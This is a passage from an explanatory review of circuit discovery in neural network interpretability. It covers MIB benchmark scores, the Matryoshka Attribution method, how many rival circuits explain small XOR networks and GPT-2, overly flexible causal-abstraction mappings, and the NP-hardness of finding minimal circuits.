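They also trained sparse models alongside an existing dense model, with linear maps to translate between their activations. When they changed a sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark rather than a double one. The effect was weaker in the other task they tried. This shows that the translation can carry a useful signal, but not that the dense model processes it through the same circuit.

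### Tests with a known circuit

Researchers rarely know a trained network's true circuit, so they can't check a method's answer directly. In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) solved this by training a network to carry out a known circuit for the task with two names. They scored each method by AUROC, which here is the chance that the method ranks a random edge from the true circuit above a random edge from outside it.

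The benchmark also uses four ordinary models and tasks that include naming, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. It measures the faithfulness of each method's circuits at sizes from 0.1% to 100% of the model's edges. CPR is the average faithfulness over these sizes, weighted by the gaps between sizes. CMD is the average distance from a faithfulness of 1, so a low CMD means that the circuits behave like the full model.

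*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) added results from an open competition. The table shows scores for the task with two names.

| Method | Known circuit, AUROC | CMD, GPT-2 Small | CMD, Qwen2.5 0.5B | CPR, GPT-2 Small | CPR, Qwen2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | – | – |
| Patching each edge | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 2.30 | 1.21 |
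| One slope per edge | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 1.20 | 0.26 |
| Slopes averaged between inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 1.85 | 1.63 |
| Slopes averaged between activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 1.82 | 1.63 |
| Learned mask | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 | – | – |
| 2025 entry: combination of methods | – | 0.03 | 0.02 | 2.43 | 1.88 |
| 2025 entry: edges with stable signs | – | 0.02 | 0.01 | 1.89 | 1.71 |

(A dash marks a score that the two studies don't list in these comparisons.)

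Patching each edge measures its individual effect exactly, yet it ranked the edges of the known circuit worse than chance. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons. The method is so slow that they gave it fewer examples, and the effects of removing edges one at a time may not predict the effect of removing many together.

A low CMD doesn't guarantee an accurate ranking either, because a circuit that behaves like the model doesn't necessarily contain the right edges. A version of the slope method that replaces activations with averages scored 0.78 on the known circuit but had a CMD of 0.29 in GPT-2 Small. Averaging slopes between inputs gave a much lower CMD of 0.03 but scored only 0.71 on the known circuit. These scores come from different networks, and there was only one known circuit, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

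The second competition entry estimates each edge's effect in repeated samples of the data and discards edges whose estimated effect changes sign between samples. It was among the best by CMD on most tasks. But on multiple-choice questions with Llama 3.1 8B, its CMD was 0.45, compared with 0.09 for the basic slope method. No method in the competition was best in every case.

### What a record score measures

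By September 2026, the method from *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) had the highest CPR on the benchmark's public leaderboard. The paper reports an average of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the next entry.

The method gives each part a score. At every training step, it picks a random number k and turns the scores into weights between 0 and 1 that add up to k. A part with a weight of 0.8 keeps 80% of its normal activation and takes the other 20% from its activation on the contrasting prompt. Gradient descent then adjusts the scores so that the model favours the correct answer more strongly. Since k varies, one set of scores has to work for circuits of every size.

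A CPR of 5.6 means that, on average, the circuits favor the correct answer by a much larger margin than the full model does, at least relative to the baseline. A circuit that behaved exactly like the model at every size would score about 1, so a score of 5.6 doesn't mean that the circuits explain the model 5.6 times as well. The margin can grow this way when the search leaves out parts that reduce it. Such a circuit shows which parts help produce the correct answer, but not how they combine with the rest in the full model.

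*Matryoshka Attribution* itself identifies this problem and another. Circuits containing up to a tenth of the network account for only about a tenth of the score, while those containing half or more account for half. Even a random ranking gains about 0.25 in that upper range, because its faithfulness rises from about 0 to 1 as the circuit grows to the full network.

The paper therefore adds a measure called compactness, which is based on how often the circuit prefers the correct answer and gives more weight to small circuits. On compactness, the Matryoshka method beat integrated gradients for some kinds of unit and came close behind it for others. This advantage is much smaller than its advantage on the leaderboard, but compactness is a more relevant test for anyone who wants a short explanation.

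### What a circuit implies about other inputs

The contrast between prompts partly determines which circuit researchers find. If both prompts end with a choice between "Mary" and "John", the circuit will leave out the parts that detect that a name should come next, because patching doesn't reveal a signal that is the same on both prompts. Mueller and colleagues point out that replacing one of the names with a random third name changes the task to choosing the correct name over a random one.

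Averages can also hide failures. Suppose the full model's margin is 3 on each of two prompts and the baseline is 0. A circuit with margins of 6 and 0 has an average margin of 3 and a faithfulness of 1, although it favors neither answer on the second prompt. The benchmark leaves out model-task pairs with accuracy below 75%. This makes sense for studying how models succeed, but a circuit for successful cases may not explain the models' errors.

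Some circuits transfer between tasks. *Matryoshka Attribution* ranked the parts of Llama 3.1 8B on one task and tested the ranking on others. The same two attention heads scored highly on subtraction, addition and calculations with months, and rankings transferred better between tasks whose rankings were similar. The paper presents this as evidence that the rankings generalise, although related calculations are among the easier cases for transfer.

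Deng and colleagues tested whether groups of features found with one style of prompt could be used to change the model's answers to another. They recorded sparse features in Gemma 2 2B on a few prompts with worked examples and grouped features in neighbouring layers that were active together. They then asked direct questions without examples while suppressing one group and amplifying another. For example, suppressing the "China" features and amplifying the "Nigeria" ones should make the model answer "Abuja" when asked for China's capital. The table shows how often such changes produced the expected answer.

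| What they changed | Country facts | Translation | Changes to verbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The concept, such as the country or word | 96% | 75% | 48% |
| The relation, such as capital or language | 93% | 98% | 23% |
| Both | 90% | 64% | 19% |

The country groups also work on prompts other than the original ones. The verb groups are much less reliable, even though the model answered every verb question correctly before the intervention. Success on one family of tasks is therefore weak evidence that the same method will work on another.

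A unit can also have a clear role in a circuit and other roles elsewhere. When Gao and colleagues checked the nodes of the quotation-mark circuit on the full range of Python code, only some kept a single meaning. Editing one of the others could affect text unrelated to quotation marks.

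## Does the evidence single out one explanation?

More than one circuit can pass the tests of faithfulness and completeness. If many do, a researcher who finds one may still have the wrong account of how the network works. In a very small network, we can test every candidate and count how many pass.

Take a network that computes exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is 1. It has four hidden neurons,

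a = ReLU(x1 − x2), b = ReLU(x2 − x1), c = ReLU(x1 + x2), d = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1),

and returns a + b + c − 2d. An output above 0.5 counts as "true".

| Input | a | b | c | d | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

If we set c and d to zero, the outputs become 0, 1, 1 and 0, which are still correct. If we set a and b to zero instead, the output is c − 2d, which also gives 0, 1, 1 and 0. The two circuits share no neurons, and they suggest different algorithms. Neurons a and b detect one input without the other, while c and d together check that at least one input is 1 but not both. Of the 16 possible subsets of the four neurons, six give the right answer on every input.

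One circuit can also have several interpretations. Neuron c takes the values 0, 1 and 2. It computes OR if every value above 0 counts as "true", but it already computes XOR if only the value 1 does, and both descriptions fit all four inputs.

### Counting explanations in small networks

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) made such counts for small trained networks. They tested two strategies researchers use. The circuit-first strategy is to look for a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour and then interpret what each piece computes. The algorithm-first strategy is to start with a candidate algorithm and then look for a place in the network that implements it.

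The algorithm-first strategy relies on causal abstraction, the idea that an algorithm describes a network if interventions on the algorithm's variables have the same effects as matching interventions on the network. To test a proposed match, the investigator runs the network on one input, called the base, and overwrites the part matched to a variable with the value that part takes on another input, called the source. They make the same replacement in the algorithm and compare the two answers. The interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of these tests on which the network and the algorithm agree.

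Suppose our hypothesis is that the four-neuron network computes p, "only x1 is 1", and q, "only x2 is 1", and outputs "true" if either holds. We match p with neuron a and q with neuron b. With (1, 0) as the base and (0, 0) as the source, exchanging p sets a to 0. The hypothesized algorithm now outputs "false", since neither p nor q holds, but the network outputs "true" because c still contributes 1. When we exchange p, the algorithm and the network agree on 13 of the 16 pairs of base and source, so the IIA is about 81%. The circuit made of a and b was perfect by itself, but the exchange takes place in the full network, where c and d are still running.

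For one small network trained on XOR, Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that reproduced its behaviour perfectly. The circuits had an average of 535.8 interpretations each, for about 45,500 circuit-interpretation pairs in total. The algorithm-first strategy gave 159 minimal mappings with perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). Both counts grew quickly with the width of the hidden layers.

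| Hidden width | Median count, circuit first | Median count, algorithm first |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38 | 8 |
| 5 | 910,000 | 3,700 |

The increase is partly because a wider network has many more subsets to test. The totals also depend on when two explanations count as different. If swapping the names "true" and "false" on one neuron makes a new interpretation, a circuit with ten neurons has 1,024 versions that differ only in naming. XOR has four possible inputs, so a circuit needs only four correct answers to be perfect. A task with thousands of inputs would eliminate many candidates, though a larger network would also supply more of them. We can therefore infer little about a language model from the exact numbers, but they do show that a very large number of candidates can get perfect scores on these tests.

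### What more outputs rule out

In the same study, Méloux and colleagues trained the same network to compute several logic gates at once, with one output for each. The number of explanations fell as the number of gates rose to four.

The four-neuron network shows why extra outputs can help. Suppose it also outputs whether both inputs are 1, and this second output comes from d. A circuit for both outputs must then include d, which rules out the circuit made of a and b and leaves five of the six. Adding a third output from a leaves three circuits, and adding a fourth from b leaves two. These two differ only in whether they include c, because none of the added outputs depends on it.

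Adding an output to a fixed network can never increase the number of sufficient circuits, because each circuit has to meet all the old requirements and one more. This may not hold in the experiment, since training on another gate also changes the weights. One likely reason the count fell is that a small network with more to compute has fewer spare neurons for duplicate routes. A decline over four gates doesn't show that the count would reach one, and widening the network greatly increases the count.

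A language model has tens of thousands of outputs at every step, but researchers usually test a circuit on the choice between two of them. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-2 circuits that only had to get the answer right with circuits that had to match the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary. They used Edge Pruning, a method that learns which connections to keep, and repeated the search with different random seeds. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections in both divided by the number in at least one. When the task was to complete a sentence with the right one of two names, the lowest overlap was 6.4% for circuits that only had to get the answer right and 34% for circuits that had to match the probabilities. On a second task, completing the documentation of Python functions, the lowest overlap rose from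 10.9% to 34.4%.

Circuit size doesn't explain the increase in overlap. The circuits that matched the whole vocabulary were larger, averaging about 499 edges for the names task compared with 320, and larger circuits overlap more by chance. But two random sets of 499 edges from a graph of this size would overlap by less than 1%. More outputs therefore appear to narrow the possibilities in a real language model, although an overlap of 34% is still far from identifying a single circuit. Chen and colleagues interpret the same numbers differently, arguing that requiring a match on the whole vocabulary keeps edges that serve the model's outputs in general and are not part of the task.

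### Different circuits in GPT-2

In that paper's main experiment, Chen and colleagues looked for different sets of edges that could each do a task with every other edge set to zero. After finding one set, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges. For the names task, they found two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges out of about 32,500, and both chose the right name every time. The two circuits shared only 96 edges, an overlap of 4.1%. On eight other tests, pairs of circuits with at least 91% accuracy overlapped by 5% to 11%.

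Chen and colleagues describe the 4.1% overlap as close to chance, but the two circuits share 96 edges, roughly twice the 46 or so that two random sets of these sizes would share. Those 96 edges may be important. When the researchers removed only the first circuit, accuracy fell to about 46%, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges remained. Either the second circuit depends on some of the shared edges, or other parts of the model interfere with it when the first circuit is missing. Either way, the second circuit is not a complete backup that works inside the model without the first.

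Twenty searches for the names task found circuits that had only 11 edges in common. Random circuits of the same size would share none. The 11 shared edges alone performed the task with over 90% accuracy. Chen and colleagues reduced them to three edges, which form a route from the input through the first block of neurons and one attention head to the output. This route was 86.7% accurate.

They argue that even these three edges are not an essential core. Removing any one of them from the full model lowered accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points, but removing any two lowered it to about 31%, worse than guessing between the two names. Removing all three from the circuits found earlier lowered average accuracy to 52.3%, and searches that had to avoid these edges found no circuit above 80% accuracy. They found good circuits without the three edges only by splitting the task in two by the order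 of the names.

There is therefore strong evidence that several sparse circuits can do the task, but only weak evidence that they have no common core. The amount of variation also depends on the method. ACDC, Conmy and colleagues' algorithm for removing edges one at a time, returned different circuits when Chen and colleagues changed the order in which it visited the attention heads. Yet when it replaced the values on removed edges with values from another prompt, every run kept the same 174 edges, about half as many as in an average circuit.

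Other methods have given similar results at the level of units. Yavuz found disjoint groups of neurons that could each change a model's answer. Sparse autoencoders trained with different random seeds learned different features.

Chen and colleagues also prove that rival circuits should be common if the effects of edges approximately add up. If 20 edges each add 1 to the margin and a margin of 10 is enough for the right answer, any ten of those edges are sufficient. There are 184,756 ways to choose ten, and each choice has a rival that shares no edge with it. In a real model the contributions are unequal, but with enough edges many subsets still have nearly the same total. The proof shows that such circuits exist but doesn't establish how many a particular model contains.

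### Mappings that are too flexible

In the algorithm-first strategy, the investigator also has to decide what kinds of mapping to allow. A variable may correspond to one neuron, to a direction across many neurons, or to a nonlinear function of a whole layer. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if any invertible mapping is allowed, a network can be matched perfectly with any algorithm that computes the same task. They assume that:

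- the possible inputs can be listed, as texts can;
- different inputs always produce different activations in every layer;
- every layer has activations that would lead to each possible output;
- the steps of the algorithm fit into the order of the network's layers;
- the network solves the task.

Because different inputs produce different activations, a layer's activations identify the input. An unrestricted mapping can therefore look up the value that the algorithm's variable should have for that input and store it in separate coordinates. After an exchange, the inverse mapping can turn the altered coordinates back into activations from which the later layers produce the algorithm's answer. The IIA is then perfect, but the mapping performs the computation that the investigator attributes to the network.

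The experiments show that a computer can learn such mappings. Sutter and colleagues used an algorithm for the names task whose one intermediate variable records the order of the names. With a flexible nonlinear mapping, the IIA reached 100% on untrained language models with random weights. Sutter and colleagues also mapped the algorithm, less accurately, onto trained models of 31 and 70 million parameters that fail at the task. The result for the random models goes beyond the theorem, which covers only networks that solve the task.

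In practice, the mappings had limits. In a small network that compares two pairs of inputs, accuracy for one of the three algorithms never rose much above 50%, roughly what guessing gives on a yes/no question. Sutter and colleagues suspect their mapping was not flexible enough for that algorithm. On the names task, mappings learned with one set of names did badly on new names. Testing on new names would therefore have exposed some of the false matches, whereas testing on new sentences with the old names did not.

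Most researchers allow only linear mappings, to which the theorem doesn't apply. For the largest model in the names experiment, linear mappings approached a perfect IIA only after training, and their IIA roughly tracked the model's accuracy. This suggests that the model uses a linear representation, though Sutter and colleagues say they can't formally justify that inference. The linear mappings' IIA also sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy, so the mappings may have learned part of the task as well.

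Allowing only linear mappings could exclude correct explanations if some variables are nonlinear. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) mentions small recurrent networks that store sequences in a clearly nonlinear way, but no such variable was known at the time in a pretrained large language model. Linear mappings are therefore a reasonable starting point, though the lack of nonlinear examples may be partly because researchers have mostly looked for linear ones.

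### How hard is it to find the smallest circuit?

An investigator might try to choose among rival circuits by taking the smallest, but that circuit can be hard to find. *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024) proves that, for networks made of layers of ReLU neurons, it is NP-hard to decide whether some circuit of at most a given number of neurons gives the network's output on one particular input. The same holds if the circuit has to match the network on every input.

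One of their proofs translates a known hard problem into a network. A clique is a group of points in a graph that are all connected to one another, and deciding whether a graph has a clique of k points is NP-hard. From any graph, Adolfi and colleagues build a network with one neuron for each point, one for each connection and two more. They set the weights so that the network has a sufficient circuit of

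k(k − 1)/2 + k + 2

neurons exactly when the graph has a clique of k points. For k = 3, these are three neurons for connections, three for points and the two extra ones, or eight in all. A fast method for finding small circuits would therefore be a fast method for finding cliques, which computer scientists believe doesn't exist.

*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) extends the analysis to many other questions about circuits. Many of these remain intractable in shallow networks, and accepting several kinds of approximate answer doesn't make them tractable.

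Some more modest questions are tractable, such as finding a quasi-minimal circuit for one input. Such a circuit works and contains at least one neuron whose removal would break it, but it may also contain neurons it doesn't need. The full network works, so if an empty one doesn't, removing neurons one at a time must eventually break the circuit. The circuit just before it breaks is quasi-minimal, and finding it takes at most one test per neuron. A different order of removal may lead to a different circuit. In the four-neuron network at the input (1, 0), removing neurons in the order a, b, d, c leaves c as the last working circuit, while the order c, d, b, a leaves a.

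NP-hardness concerns the worst case. If P ≠ NP, as is widely conjectured, no method can be both fast and correct on every network. However, the networks in the proofs encode arbitrary graphs, and training may produce networks with structure that makes the search easier. The theorem alone therefore doesn't establish how hard the search is for a typical trained network.

Adolfi and colleagues argue that worst-case analysis is justified because we know too little about trained networks to assume helpful structure. They also take the unreliable results of existing search methods as a sign that the real problems are hard. Their results cover methods that may fail in a small number of cases. This strengthens their argument but isn't conclusive, because those cases are counted across all possible networks, and trained networks might be a small and unusual subset. For now, a researcher who reports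 a small circuit can usually show that it works, but not that it is the smallest possible.

### Does uniqueness matter?

Méloux and colleagues consider whether an explanation has to be unique. An explanation may be good enough for many purposes if it helps people predict and change what the network does. All 85 perfect XOR circuits meet the simplest version of this standard, since they give the same answers on all four inputs.

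Interventions can reveal differences between circuits that agree on ordinary inputs. In the four-neuron network, someone who knew only the circuit made of a and b would expect removing those two neurons to stop the network from computing XOR, but it would still compute XOR through c and d. Their explanation predicts the outputs perfectly but would mislead them if they tried to control the network. In GPT-2, by contrast, removing either of the two large circuits reduced accuracy on the names task to about 46%, so someone who wanted to disable that ability could use either one. Whether a non-unique explanation is good enough therefore depends on the intervention, and investigators have to test the intervention they care about.

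Stricter criteria could also reduce the number of candidates. The IIA ruled out the match with a and b that looked perfect in isolation, and testing on new names revealed mappings that worked only on the old ones. But the 159 mappings for the XOR network were all minimal and passed the interchange test perfectly, so any further criterion would have to distinguish among them on some other basis.

Simplicity doesn't always single out one explanation. The circuits {a, b} and {c, d} have two neurons each, so size doesn't distinguish them. In GPT-2, the smallest circuit for the names task has three edges and is 86.7% accurate, while the circuits with more than a thousand edges are 100% accurate, so someone has to decide how much accuracy to give up for a smaller circuit. Sutter and colleagues find the same difficulty with mappings, because there is no principled way to weigh a mapping's complexity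 against its IIA. Training also doesn't guarantee that a network uses the simplest mechanism available to it.

Another reply is that several explanations can be true together because they describe the network at different levels. This works well for some of the rivals above. Neuron c counts how many inputs are 1, so it can be read as either "at least one" or XOR. Interpretations that differ only through renaming, or through the weight symmetries of ReLU networks, are also compatible. The totals of 85 circuits and 159 mappings don't show how many of the rivals can be reconciled in this way.

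Two circuits that share no neurons can be parts of one larger explanation, even though they are not descriptions at different levels. The four-neuron network computes XOR twice and adds the results. This account includes both circuits and predicts what happens when we remove either one. The only mistake is to present one circuit as the whole mechanism. The argument by Chen and colleagues suggests a similar account of GPT-2, in which many edges each add a little to the right answer and many small subsets happen to add enough. This would explain why the searches keep finding different circuits, but the account might involve thousands of edges, and people look for circuits because they want something short enough to understand.
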